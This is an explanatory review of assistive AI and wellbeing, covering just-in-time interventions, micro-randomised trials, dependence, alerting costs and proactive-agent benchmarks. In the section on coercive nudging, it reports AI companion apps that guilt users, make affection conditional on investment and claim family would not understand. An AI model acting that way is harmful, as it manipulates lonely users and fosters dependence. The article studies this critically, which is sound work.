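# Wellbeing support, intrusiveness and dependence in assistive AI systems

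## What assistive systems try to relieve, and what their help can cost

An assistive system is software or a machine that helps a person with a task or a state of mind, either on request or unprompted. Examples include chatbots that people turn to for comfort, watches that prompt their wearers to breathe slowly, office software that offers help before anyone asks, and robots that guide a weak arm through an exercise. Many of these products aim to shorten the time people spend stressed, lonely, overloaded, confused or exhausted. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite recent US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice.

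Assistive systems can also do harm. A prompt may interrupt a conversation, a companion app may pressure its user to keep talking, and someone who always calms down with a machine's help may get worse at doing it alone. People who build and study these systems disagree about how much harm to accept in exchange for relief.

### The loop

The products differ a good deal, but they follow the same cycle. The system observes the person, infers their state, decides whether to act, delivers help and observes the response, which feeds into the next round. *Designing Positive AI* (van der Maden, 2024), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, uses terms from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to describe this cycle as a feedback loop in which sensors measure signs of wellbeing and actuators respond to the measurements.

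Health researchers have a more specific version, the just-in-time adaptive intervention. As *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* explains, the idea is to match the kind, amount and timing of support to a person's condition and surroundings as these change. Someone who builds one has to fill in several blanks, and *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, a paper on trials that randomise each prompt separately, fills them in for a programme that helps people quit smoking:

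- The decision points, when the programme may act, come every two hours of the waking day.
- The tailoring variable, the information on which the choice rests, is the participant's own rating of their stress.
- The options are to suggest an easy self-control strategy, to suggest a more demanding one, or to send nothing.
- A decision rule, a set of if-then statements, links the stress rating to an option.
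- The near-term outcome is whether the participant used such strategies in the past hour. The long-term outcome is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

Within the hour, the programme can only record whether someone tried a strategy, but the outcome it was built for is three months away.

A chatbot runs the loop through text. Suppose someone types that they have quarrelled with their sister and cannot sleep. The model detects distress from the wording, and perhaps from stored conversations, and replies. The person's next message gives some indication of whether the reply helped. The person usually starts the conversation, so they mostly decide when the chatbot acts.

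A wearable that prompts its user has to detect the right moment by itself. Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, used a heart sensor to look for drops in the small variations between heartbeats, which may mark moments of strain. Movement also changes these variations, so the researchers first spent a 12-hour day learning each participant's normal pattern. They then flagged any minute in which the variation fell at least half a standard deviation below what the person's movement predicted. Thirteen flagged minutes out of 28 triggered a prompt on the phone. In the first of their two studies, participants then rated their stress, breathed at six breaths a minute for one minute, and rated it again. Felt stress fell after these prompts, but it also fell after prompts at random times, so the relief people felt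 did not depend on the sensor finding the right moment.

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built SpotMe, a browser extension for office work that takes in a user's screen, speech and clicks while they explore a page of public statistics. It then stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly. Before building it, they had a researcher secretly play the assistant for 14 people. When one participant misread a 35% figure on a chart as 70%, the researcher corrected the mistake. Participants took up 38 of the 70 unrequested interventions.

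In a typical rehabilitation exercise, a stroke patient reaches for a target while a robot arm supports the hand. Sensors measure the hand's position and speed, a controller estimates whether the patient can finish the movement alone, and motors add force if the hand stalls or drifts. The robot repeats this loop many times a second. If the motors complete every reach, the movements are perfect but the patient gets little exercise.

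### Bad states, and three things called wellbeing

A degraded state is a period in which a person feels or functions worse than they would want to. Time in state is the total time they spend in such states over a given period, such as a week. Economists and psychologists have used a similar measure for whole populations. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) defend their U-index, the fraction of time that people spend in an unpleasant emotional state, but stress that they did not mean it to capture every aspect of wellbeing. Time in state is also a partial measure, because it counts a minute of mild irritation the same as a minute of panic.

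It also gives little information about two of the three things people mean by wellbeing. The first is mood, how a person feels right now or felt today. The second is life satisfaction, a person's judgement of how their life is going overall. The third is long-run functioning, which covers whether someone keeps their friendships, makes progress on what they care about, and copes when things go wrong. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "well-being" in roughly this third sense and lists less regret, better self-regulation and more accurate beliefs among its signs.

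The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes similar distinctions in its survey guidance for official statistics. It separates affect (feelings at a particular time), life evaluation and eudaimonia, which is a person's sense of living well, of being competent and free, and of doing worthwhile things. Eudaimonia is close to long-run functioning but not the same, since people can feel competent while their skills decline.

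An evening with a companion chatbot can improve wellbeing in one sense but not in others. It may lift a lonely man's mood for three hours without changing his view of his life. If he used to spend that evening phoning a friend, his functioning may even suffer, though a measure of time in state would still record three good hours.

Some unpleasant states are worth having. Anderson and colleagues give the examples of a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy, and an athlete who suffers through a session but is proud of setting a personal record. Grief is another example, since many people who mourn a parent would not want a program to talk them out of it, even if it could. The definition of a degraded state allows for this because it depends on what the person would want, which a heart sensor cannot measure.

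Confusion is an awkward case because a student who is stuck on a proof may be about to understand it or may be wasting time. According to *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), students often fail to ask for help when they need it, and some use help to avoid thinking, for instance by requesting hints until the answer appears. The two kinds of confusion can look alike from outside, and Khan and colleagues point out that a person making sense of data may behave much like a person in difficulty.

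### Intrusiveness, coercive nudging and dependence

Intrusiveness is the burden a system places on people by interrupting or monitoring them. Interruptions are easier to notice than monitoring. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tried an AI helper in a game complained about advice they had not requested, and one of them said the helper gave away the answer before the question. Several of the same players liked its explanations when they sought them out, so the problem was how the helper delivered its advice.

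Monitoring continues even when the system is silent. Once participants in the SpotMe study could inspect what the assistant used, some took on extra work to help it interpret them better, changing how they clicked, highlighted and spoke.

A nudge steers people by changing how choices are presented, without removing options or altering incentives much. An app that puts the breathing exercise at the top of the screen nudges its user. Coercive nudging uses pressure, guilt, fear or obstacles to make declining hard. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) gives clear examples involving AI companions. Users described companions that said they needed the user and made their love conditional on how much the user invested in the relationship. Some companions claimed that friends or family would not understand the user. These users could still close the app, but some had come to feel responsible for the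 companion's feelings.

Dependence needs more care, because most of the behaviour that leads to it is harmless. Reliance is regular use of a system for something, whether good or bad for the user. It becomes dependence when it harms the user, when the user would reject it on reflection, or when the user cannot stop without distress. Applying these tests does not require deciding how many hours of use are too many. Similarly, when people use AI for emotional support, Nguyen and colleagues look for use that has become compulsive, crowds out other people, or weakens a person's judgement, rather than treating reliance as a problem in itself.

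Askell and Carlsmith also apply the test of reflection in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values that the developer Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They accept the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse after thinking about it. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on the model is acceptable, but the judgement changes if they have said that they want to improve.

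Eyeglasses are the standard example of harmless dependence. Their wearers rely on them every waking hour and would readily say so. Losing them is upsetting, but it only returns wearers to the poor eyesight they had before. This suggests a stricter test of distress, which counts only distress beyond what the return of the original problem would cause.

Dependence on a navigation app is more debatable. A driver who follows spoken directions for two years may never learn the streets, and may then struggle to find the way when the phone dies. A tourist will not care about this, but someone who has moved to the city for good might if asked, and a taxi driver probably should.

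Online services can be withdrawn from people who rely on them, a risk that glasses hardly pose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes emotional dependence from material dependence, which can arise when an assistant handles a person's scheduling, information searches and other key tasks. The risk is greater if the developer has not committed to keeping the service running on fair terms. Emotional ties can also be cut off when a service closes. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down.

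### Three hundred minutes

A small calculation shows how relief and dependence can grow together. The numbers are invented; no trial produced them.

A person has ten stressful episodes a week, each lasting 30 minutes. They start using a system that shortens seven of them to 20 minutes. Over some months, they stop practising their own ways of calming down because help usually arrives, and the three episodes the system misses now last 36 minutes each. This is learned reliance, a decline in a person's own effort or skill caused by repeated help.

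| | Episodes with help | Episodes without help | Time in state per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | none | 10 × 30 min | 300 min |
| With the system | 7 × 20 min | 3 × 36 min | 248 min |
| After the system is gone | none | 10 × 36 min | 360 min |

The weekly total falls by 52 minutes, about 17%, which is a real relief. But the total barely shows that the person has also become slower to recover. Slower recovery adds six minutes to each of three episodes, 18 minutes in all, while the seven shortened episodes save 70. If the system is removed, the week becomes an hour worse than it was at the start, at least until the person's old skills return.

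The loss is harder to notice when the system covers more episodes. If it covered all ten, weekly time in state would drop to 200 minutes, and no unaided episodes would remain in which to notice the slower recovery. Withdrawing the system would still raise the total to 360 minutes. Even if it covered only seven of the ten, unaided episodes would have to last more than 53 minutes each before the weekly total rose back above 300 minutes, and by then a week without the system would include almost nine hours of stress.

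An evaluator has to time unaided recovery separately to detect this. The three missed episodes provide some of that data, though they may differ from the other seven in ways that affect how long they last. The total also leaves out any prompts that arrived when nothing was wrong.

### Four views

People will want to change different parts of this example. Some would try to reach the other three episodes and get to all ten sooner, because every minute of distress matters and people often do not ask for help. Others would interrupt rarely, because each prompt takes attention and the system will sometimes be wrong about the person's state. A third group would let the user decide what the system may observe, when it may speak and whether to accept a slower recovery. A fourth group thinks a system should build the user's own capacity and withdraw as the person improves. They would look first at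 the 36 minutes and want that figure to end up below 30.

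## The case for acting early

Advocates of early action would first point to the three episodes a week that the system in that example missed. Each ran its full length, and a system that stepped in unprompted might have shortened all three. They argue that people in a bad state often do not ask for help, that help does the most good while the state lasts, and that there are too few human helpers to be available whenever they are needed.

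### Who asks, and when

Asking for help takes effort, even when the problem is small. Some online surveys let respondents click for explanations of difficult terms. Often fewer than 10% do so, as Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, and people have often misread a question before any help reaches them.

Stress can make it harder for people to use the tools that track it. *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021) describes people whose smartwatches tracked their stress, most of whom stopped checking the readings regularly after a month or two. When something difficult came up, they felt overwhelmed and focused on the problem rather than the watch. One wearer, whose stress reading had reached 80 to 90%, complained that the watch never gave a reminder. This person wanted one in the moment, along with a way to calm down, such as music.

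The time in which help is useful can be short. According to *Sense2Stop*, the protocol for a trial of stress prompts (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021), most people who relapse after giving up smoking do so in the first week, and the stress that sets off a relapse tends to come in the hours just before the cigarette. Advice given at an appointment the following week would be too late to prevent that relapse. Delay can also let one difficulty add to the next. Liu and colleagues argue that in a long form or exam, one hard question reduces the effort people have left for the next, so failing to help at the right moment may do more harm than offering help that isn't needed.

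Human helpers cannot cover those hours. Participants in Sense2Stop get four coaching sessions, the number that Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for older people, pays for per attempt to quit. Only two of those sessions come after the day they quit, and each is a phone call of about ten minutes. *Suitability of just-in-time adaptive intervention in post-COVID-19-related symptoms*, a review, states that remote support in general draws on different resources from face-to-face counselling and could reach more people. It also reports that such programmes are expensive to develop and that there is limited evidence that they work.

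### The parts of a just-in-time intervention

Health researchers distinguish "pull" support, which a person has to seek, from "push" support, which a program starts. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, a trial protocol, classes just-in-time adaptive interventions as push support. Nahum-Shani, Murphy, Klasnja and others developed the framework for these interventions, and Nahum-Shani and colleagues describe its aim as providing the "right type of support, at the right time, in the right amount".

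The right time for a just-in-time adaptive intervention depends on more than need. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines the terms. In a state of vulnerability, a person is at risk of something bad. In a state of opportunity, a good change is within reach. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* gives the example of someone with social anxiety who is already in a public place and could approach a stranger. Receptivity is the person's ability and willingness to take in and use the support. A driver in heavy traffic, for example, may be badly stressed but unable to do a breathing exercise.

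HeartSteps, a phone programme that encourages walking, has the same parts as the stop-smoking programme described earlier. Its long-term outcome, regular physical activity, changes too slowly to guide decisions within a day, so its designers chose a near-term outcome, the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. There are up to five decision points a day, at times the user picks. The tailoring variables include the time of day, the weather and the user's location. The intervention options are to suggest a walk, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing.

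A decision rule might be to suggest a walk outside if the user is at work in the afternoon and the weather is dry. Another rule covers availability. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a statistical paper that reuses data from the HeartSteps trial, explains that HeartSteps sends nothing if the sensors show that the user is already walking.

Decision rules are hard to write because so little is known about how behaviour changes from minute to minute. Klasnja and colleagues point out that, with rare exceptions, behavioural theories "do not specify dynamics of human behavior at a granular enough level". A theory that stress leads to smoking may not be enough to determine whether to send a prompt in the third minute of stress, the thirtieth, or before it begins.

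### Randomising every prompt

Klasnja and colleagues proposed the micro-randomised trial to supply the missing evidence. An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to the programme or a comparison group, whereas a micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point. HeartSteps ran for six weeks with 44 adults and up to five decision points a day, which allowed up to 9,240 randomisations. A small trial can therefore detect modest effects, because it compares moments with and without a prompt in the same people.

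The trial estimates the effect of one prompt on what happens next:

effect at decision point t = average near-term outcome with a prompt at t − average near-term outcome without a prompt at t

The averages cover everyone who is available then, whatever prompts they received earlier. Because prompts are assigned by chance, moments with and without a prompt should not differ systematically in stress, weather or anything else. Researchers can estimate the effect separately for stressed and unstressed moments, for example, to learn whether the decision rule should include stress. They can also compare early weeks with late ones to see whether people have stopped responding.

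A micro-randomised trial measures the effect of each prompt, not the effect of having the system at all. The difference matters for dependence because the benefit of each prompt can grow while the person gets worse at coping alone. In the previous section's invented example, help first cut an episode from 30 minutes to 20, saving ten. Once the person had stopped practising, an episode without help lasted 36 minutes, so the same help saved 16. To detect this decline, researchers would need a comparison group that never had the system, or a period of measurement after its withdrawal.

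### HeartSteps and Sense2Stop

Averaged over the six weeks, a HeartSteps suggestion added 35 steps to the next half hour, on top of an average of 253. This 14% increase amounts to about 20 seconds of walking and was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

At the start of the trial, any suggestion added 167 steps, and a suggestion to walk added 271, which more than doubled the usual count. Both effects declined steeply as the weeks passed, which the averages don't show. Prompts can clearly get people moving, but first-week results are not enough to judge a programme that someone will use for a year.

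Sense2Stop bears more directly on the concern with bad states. Battalio and colleagues planned for 75 smokers to wear a chest band, which records heartbeat and breathing, and a motion sensor on each wrist for four days before quitting and ten days after. An algorithm on the phone classes each minute as probably stressed or probably not. The software then randomises minutes of both kinds to a prompt or no prompt. A prompt might read "Time to surf your mood" and offer to open an app with a short exercise, which the participant can cancel. The main outcome is whether the participant is stressed in the next two hours, and the second is whether they smoke.

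The trial tests whether prompts help more when people are stressed. Battalio and colleagues expect stress to raise the risk of smoking, which makes help more valuable, but also to interfere with thinking, which makes people less receptive. They predict that prompts will work better during stress. If the interference outweighs the greater need for help, a system should send prompts before the stress begins or after it eases.

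Stressed minutes are much rarer than calm ones, so giving every minute the same chance of a prompt would leave few prompts in the moments that matter most. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) therefore randomises the two kinds of minute separately. In their calculations, the planners assumed that the effect of a prompt would first rise and then fade as people grew used to it. The fading in HeartSteps makes that assumption plausible, but it was not a finding. Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registry entries, gives August 2019 as the completion date of Sense2Stop. The protocol describes a careful test of early action but reports no effect size, because it is a plan.

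### Learning what people will accept

Both trials randomized when prompts were sent. A finished product needs a rule for when to send them, and software can learn one from users' responses. Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, tried this with 70 students in India for two weeks. Every hour from morning to evening, an app asked the students what they were doing and whether they had company. It then suggested a small task, such as neck rolls, calling a loved one or writing down a worry, and asked whether they would do it at that moment. The algorithm received a reward of 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "yes, but not feasible right now" and 0 for "no".

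The algorithm, Thompson sampling, balances suggesting tasks that have worked against trying tasks it has little data on. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task, which narrows as evidence accumulates. Each time, it draws one number at random from each range, suggests the task with the highest number, and updates that task's range after the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has accepted neck rolls eight of ten times and journal writing two of four times. If the system started by treating every success rate as equally likely, the draw for journal writing will exceed the draw for neck rolls about one time in seven. The student therefore gets mostly neck rolls, with an occasional journal suggestion in case the early refusals were bad luck. If the refusals continue, journal suggestions become rare.

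Sahu and colleagues started their algorithm with answers from 19 other students about which tasks were feasible during which activities. In the main study, the average reward exceeded their baseline of 0.5 in every context. A student who always answered "yes, but not feasible right now" would have averaged 0.5, so the result suggests that the app found tasks students felt able to do.

The study does not show that the suggested tasks helped. Sahu and colleagues told participants that they did not have to perform the task, and did not track whether anyone did or felt better for it. They set out to study receptivity, so it made sense to reward the algorithm when people accepted a suggestion. In a product, the same reward could favor less helpful suggestions. Suppose people accept "observe your surroundings" nine times in ten, and each acceptance shortens a bad spell by one minute. They accept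 "write down a worry" only four times in ten, but each acceptance shortens it by five minutes. On average, suggesting worry-writing then saves two minutes and suggesting looking around saves 0.9, but an algorithm rewarded for acceptance will settle on looking around.

Such an algorithm had plenty of easy tasks to choose from, including funny videos and mobile games. At least 84% of the students in the preliminary survey thought they could observe their surroundings during each of the ten activities. Writing down a worry fell below the 40% cut-off for six of the activities, often for good reason, since it would be unsafe while cycling, for example.

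A prompt can't help unless someone accepts it, but acceptance is only the first step, and a learning system can be rewarded for a later one. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a successor to the first HeartSteps whose learning algorithm uses step counts, which rise only if people walk. For stress, the equivalent would be the Sense2Stop outcome, stress over the next two hours. Measuring that outcome requires sensors and a reliable algorithm, whereas a tap on "yes" is very easy to record, so developers may be tempted to use the tap instead.

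### Timed help, and waiting for it

The importance of timing is less certain than the name "just-in-time" suggests. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a review of 62 just-in-time programmes, found that 71% of the evaluations aimed to test whether the programme was feasible, acceptable or usable. *A systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to promote physical activity* called for comparisons between timed and untimed support. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues made that comparison for their breathing prompts and found that randomly timed prompts also brought relief.

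Even the more encouraging longer trials leave the question open. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, 11.5% of smokers invited to install the app Quit Sense had verifiably stayed off cigarettes at six months, compared with 2.9% of those who received only a link to a public stop-smoking website. The trial was small, and the return rate for usable saliva samples, needed to verify abstinence, was only 39%. The comparison group had no app, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of good timing from that of having any app.

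Liu and colleagues tested timing more directly. They had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions in a laboratory while sensors tracked their sweat and mouse movements. A model estimated how overloaded each person was. When the estimate crossed a threshold, a pop-up offered help, and anyone who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

After every question, the system adjusted the threshold. If a participant answered incorrectly without being offered help, the threshold dropped so that help would come sooner. If they declined an offer and answered correctly, it rose. In one comparison condition the adjustments were reversed, and in another they were random. All participants completed all three conditions in random order.

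Participants answered 62% of questions correctly with well-timed help, 55% with random adjustments and 51% with reversed ones. They accepted 68% of offers in the well-timed condition, 44% in the random condition and 39% in the reversed one. This is better evidence for timing than most of the field has, but people in the well-timed condition also took help more often, almost ten times in 20 questions compared with six or seven, so some of the gain may come from quantity. The often-cited rise from 41% to 62% is measured from a practice block that always came first, and the study had no randomised condition without help.

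In one study, 22 of the 32 participants said afterwards that they preferred the system to take the initiative, while three wanted more control. Thirty did not find it disruptive. These results support acting early, since most participants seemed happy to receive help without having to ask for it.

The best objection to that view comes from the same interviews. One participant said of a block with frequent help, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway." Another kept waiting in a later block for help that did not come, and a third was frustrated for the same reason. These expectations formed within a few dozen questions, in a session that lasted about an hour. Liu and colleagues worry that timely help builds trust, that trust increases reliance, and that a general preference for automatic help could push designers towards systems that intervene more and more.

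The study's own threshold rule tends to make the system offer help earlier. The threshold started at 12 and fell by one each time a participant accepted help and answered correctly. Ten such successes in a row would bring it down to two, at which point the system would offer help at the slightest sign of effort. The threshold rose again only when the participant declined an offer or answered correctly without one. Someone who uses the help well therefore gets more of it and has fewer chances to show that they could manage alone.

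### Limits on dose and timing

Defenders of early action reply that a system can act first without acting constantly. Sense2Stop sends about three prompts a day on average and never more than six, with at least an hour between them. These limits also leave people to handle many stressful moments themselves. But limits alone do not stop people from waiting for help. Some participants in the study by Liu and colleagues grew frustrated when help they had come to expect did not arrive, and an unexplained limit could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system should at least show whether it is currently offering help and let people switch to asking for it.

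A schedule that the user writes makes the help more predictable. HeartSteps users choose their own times, and *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having people describe their day to a voice agent in advance. The idea is that people can say when they expect to be willing to act, which sensors struggle to infer. Sixteen people tried it, and most of the problems came from converting what they said into a schedule. One said they would start studying at 2pm, but the system recorded free time from 2pm to 6pm. Others turned down times when they were free because they expected to be tired. Another told the agent several times that they did not need its help, but it kept proposing a time. The researchers did not send any prompts, so it is still unknown whether such schedules improve wellbeing.

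Cooldowns, or minimum gaps between prompts, have stronger support. In *Earinter*, Fang, Chan and colleagues (2026) built earbuds that count how often a person chews before swallowing and prompt the wearer when they eat too fast. To choose the gap, they gave ten people prompts every 10, 20 or 30 seconds during a meal. Average annoyance on a five-point scale was 3.0 at 10 seconds, 2.7 at 20 and 2.3 at 30. Six of the ten preferred 30 seconds, which became the minimum.

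Fourteen fast eaters then used the earbuds for 13 days. They chewed 26.4 times per swallow on days with prompts and a summary after each meal, and 17.9 times on days with only a reminder beforehand. They chewed 26.3 times per swallow on a day with no support, straight after the days with prompts.

This result addresses the worry about waiting more directly than the cooldown does. The earbuds reminded people to do something they then did themselves, whereas the language model in the survey study explained the question for them. Early reminders like these give people practice, and here the effect lasted at least until the next day. However, one day is a short test, and the participants were still weighing their food and filming their meals for the researchers.

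## The case for interrupting rarely

Some people argue that assistive systems should rarely interrupt. They accept that a prompt can help, but object that every prompt, useful or not, takes attention from whatever a person is doing. They want systems to stay silent by default and speak only when the help is likely to outweigh the interruption.

The argument dates back to at least the late 1990s, when researchers at Microsoft were working on software to decide when to tell office workers about new email. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) described the method and called human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity in human-computer interaction". Computers and networks had become far faster over the previous twenty years, but people could still hold only a handful of things in mind.

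A later survey, *Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017), reports that interruptions can slow people down and cause errors, especially on complex tasks, and that people need time to pick up where they left off. Interruptions can also make people annoyed and anxious, which is a problem for a product meant to calm them. They do less harm when they concern the current task, and people tolerate a good deal of interruption to avoid missing something important.

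### The net value of an alert

Horvitz and his co-authors compare two costs. The first is the expected cost of alerting (ECA), which depends on what the person is doing:

ECA = sum over states of attention F of p(F) × C(F)

Here p(F) is the probability that the person is in state F, such as concentrated writing or casual conversation, and C(F) is the cost of an alert in that state.

The second is the expected cost of delayed review (ECDR), or what the person loses by reading a message late. If the message arrives at time t₀ and the person reads it at time t, then:

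ECDR = (t − t₀) × sum over classes of urgency H of p(H) × L(H)

L(H) is the loss per minute for a message of urgency H. Most people check their messages sooner or later anyway, so an alert saves only the loss between now and then. That saving is the expected value of transmitting the alert (EVTA). The net value of the alert (NEVA) is what remains after subtracting the cost of interrupting:

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

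The system should alert when the net value is positive.

Suppose an app could suggest a break to someone who has worked through lunch and would otherwise open the app on their own in 30 minutes. Using invented numbers, there is a 10% chance that the break is urgent and each minute of delay causes a loss of 1.1, and a 90% chance that it is not urgent and each minute causes a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.2 a minute. An alert causes a loss of 10 if the person is in deep focus and 1 if they are idle.

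| | Now | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of alerting | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Chance of deep focus | 70% | 30% |
| Cost of alerting | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 |
| Net value | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Decision | Wait | Alert |

The ten-minute wait adds a delay penalty of 2, so waiting and then alerting has a total penalty of 5.7, compared with 7.3 for alerting at once and 6 for never alerting. In this example, most of the benefit comes from holding back at the start, and the well-timed alert adds only 0.3.

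A designer can also make alerts less disruptive. Horvitz and colleagues note that a message that covers someone's work until they dismiss it disrupts them more than one that appears briefly and fades. Grouping suggestions into one alert also reduces interruptions. If the disruption from an alert is rated at 7.3, two suggestions with a benefit of 4 each would not justify separate alerts. A single alert carrying both has a benefit of 8, and is justified if the disruption from the longer message is rated below 8. Adding the benefits overstates the total if the two suggestions overlap.

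*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programming assistants. It lists staying silent as one of the assistant's possible actions, along with notifying, asking a question and drafting something. The assistant stays silent unless another action's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Programmers' reactions support the idea that timing affects how disruptive an interruption is. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 professional developers use an assistant for five days of their normal work. It offered to improve their code at three points. Just after developers committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's record), they took up 52% of 155 offers. Just after they turned down an AI edit, they took up 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. One participant said these offers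 felt "like advertisement".

The second moment did worse even though someone who has just rejected an edit probably still needs the code. Timing may not explain the whole gap, because the two kinds of offer also differed in content. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier study. Programmers engaged with 53% of 398 unrequested offers, were disrupted by 12%, and did not respond to 35%. Offers made between tasks generally worked best. The assistant also treated a new comment or selected code as a sign that the programmer wanted help, but in many cases the programmer did not.

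### Rare states and false alarms

The calculation above assumes the person's state is roughly known. In practice a system has to infer it, and a rare state is hard to detect without many false alarms, in which the system intervenes when the person didn't need or want help.

Suppose that a person is acutely stressed 5% of the time. A detector catches 90% of the stressed moments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the others (its specificity). Over 1,000 checks:

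- The person is stressed at 50 checks, and the detector raises the alarm at 45 of them.
- The person is fine at 950 checks, and the detector raises the alarm at 95 of them.

That makes 140 alarms, and 95 of them, about two in three, are false. If the system checks every five minutes for 16 hours, it will raise about 27 alarms a day, about 18 of them when the person is fine.

A more sensitive detector would barely help. Even if it caught every stressed moment, 66% of its alarms would still be false. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut that share to 17%. Checking only when stress is more common would also help. If someone who has just quit smoking is stressed 30% of the time during certain hours, only about one in five of the original detector's alarms would be false during those hours.

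The same arithmetic makes it hard to apply test-set results to everyday use. The best-known test of unprompted help is ProactiveBench, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Agent*. An AI model reads a log of a user's activity and either proposes a task or stays silent. The test set has 233 events from coding, writing and daily life. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, count about 24% of these events as requiring help. At that rate, about one in four alerts from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be false. If the detector were looking for a state present 5% of the time, about two in three alerts would be false.

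### A threshold for speaking

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) turn the weighing of costs into a rule for language models. Their system, also called PRISM, estimates the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that they would accept an offer of it (p_accept). A developer sets one cost for a false alarm (C_FA) and another for a false negative (C_FN), which means staying silent when the user needed help and would have accepted it.

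Speaking has a cost only if the user rejects the offer, so its expected cost is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. The expected cost of silence is p_accept × p_need × C_FN. The system should speak when the first is no greater than the second, which rearranges to:

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. In the stress example, the person was actually stressed in 45 of 140 alarms, so p_need after an alarm is 0.32. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.32), or 0.61, and the system should speak only if the user is fairly likely to accept. If p_need were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.36, and a user with an even chance of accepting would get an offer that the higher threshold would have ruled out.

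PRISM makes quick estimates first. If p_accept is close to the threshold (within 0.1 in the preferred setting), the model reasons about the case at greater length before deciding. About 11% of cases get this longer reasoning.

On ProactiveBench, users would have rejected 23% of the offers from a small model trained in this way. Fu and colleagues call this share the false-alarm rate. It measures how many offers were unwanted, and says nothing directly about how often the system disturbs someone who is fine. The older systems in their comparison did much worse:

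| System | Offers rejected | Share of wanted help offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 98% |
| Best model from the original ProactiveBench paper | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 98% |
| PRISM | 23% | 99% |

The first four systems missed almost nothing because they interrupted nearly every time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model also used as PRISM's teacher, closed most of the gap without the new rule, so a fair measure of PRISM's contribution is closer to five percentage points than to 27.

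Newer general models still interrupt too often when used alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested several with the benchmark's original instructions and judge, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table. The judge rejected 34% of the offers from Claude Opus 4.7, 41% from GPT-5.4 and 57% from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These rates fell to 32%, 37% and 41%, respectively, with the addition of a small model that controlled when the main model ran and selected the relevant files and applications for it. Given one random event that required help and one that didn't, the small model ranked the first higher only 74% of the time.

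One of PRISM's own tests gives a reason not to trust the formula too much. Fu and colleagues applied three rules to the model before its special training. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than the one that adapts to need, with fewer rejected offers (28% against 32%) and help offered in more of the cases where it was wanted (92% against 72%). They attribute this to poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The untrained model's estimates of need were too noisy for a threshold that depends on them. Fu and colleagues report that the adaptive rule does better after training and a further correction, but even the corrected estimates of need were off by 12 percentage points on average.

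It is also unclear which rule produced the results. According to an appendix, the reported results use a different formula for the threshold, p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN). With C_FA = 1 and C_FN = 2, this threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.64 as p_need goes from 0.32 to 0.9, so the system would become more reluctant to speak as need grew. The original derivation is sound, but the benchmark scores may not test it.

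For wellbeing, the larger problem is that the labels only predict whether a user would accept help. Lu and colleagues had three annotators read each event and mark whether a user would accept the proposed task, and their stated goal is to maximise the acceptance rate. Fu and colleagues mostly replaced the annotators with a vote among three language models, which agreed with a group of seven volunteers on 89% of the events they checked. Neither study measured whether the help did the user any good, so a high score, as in the phone study in India, shows only that people would probably accept it.

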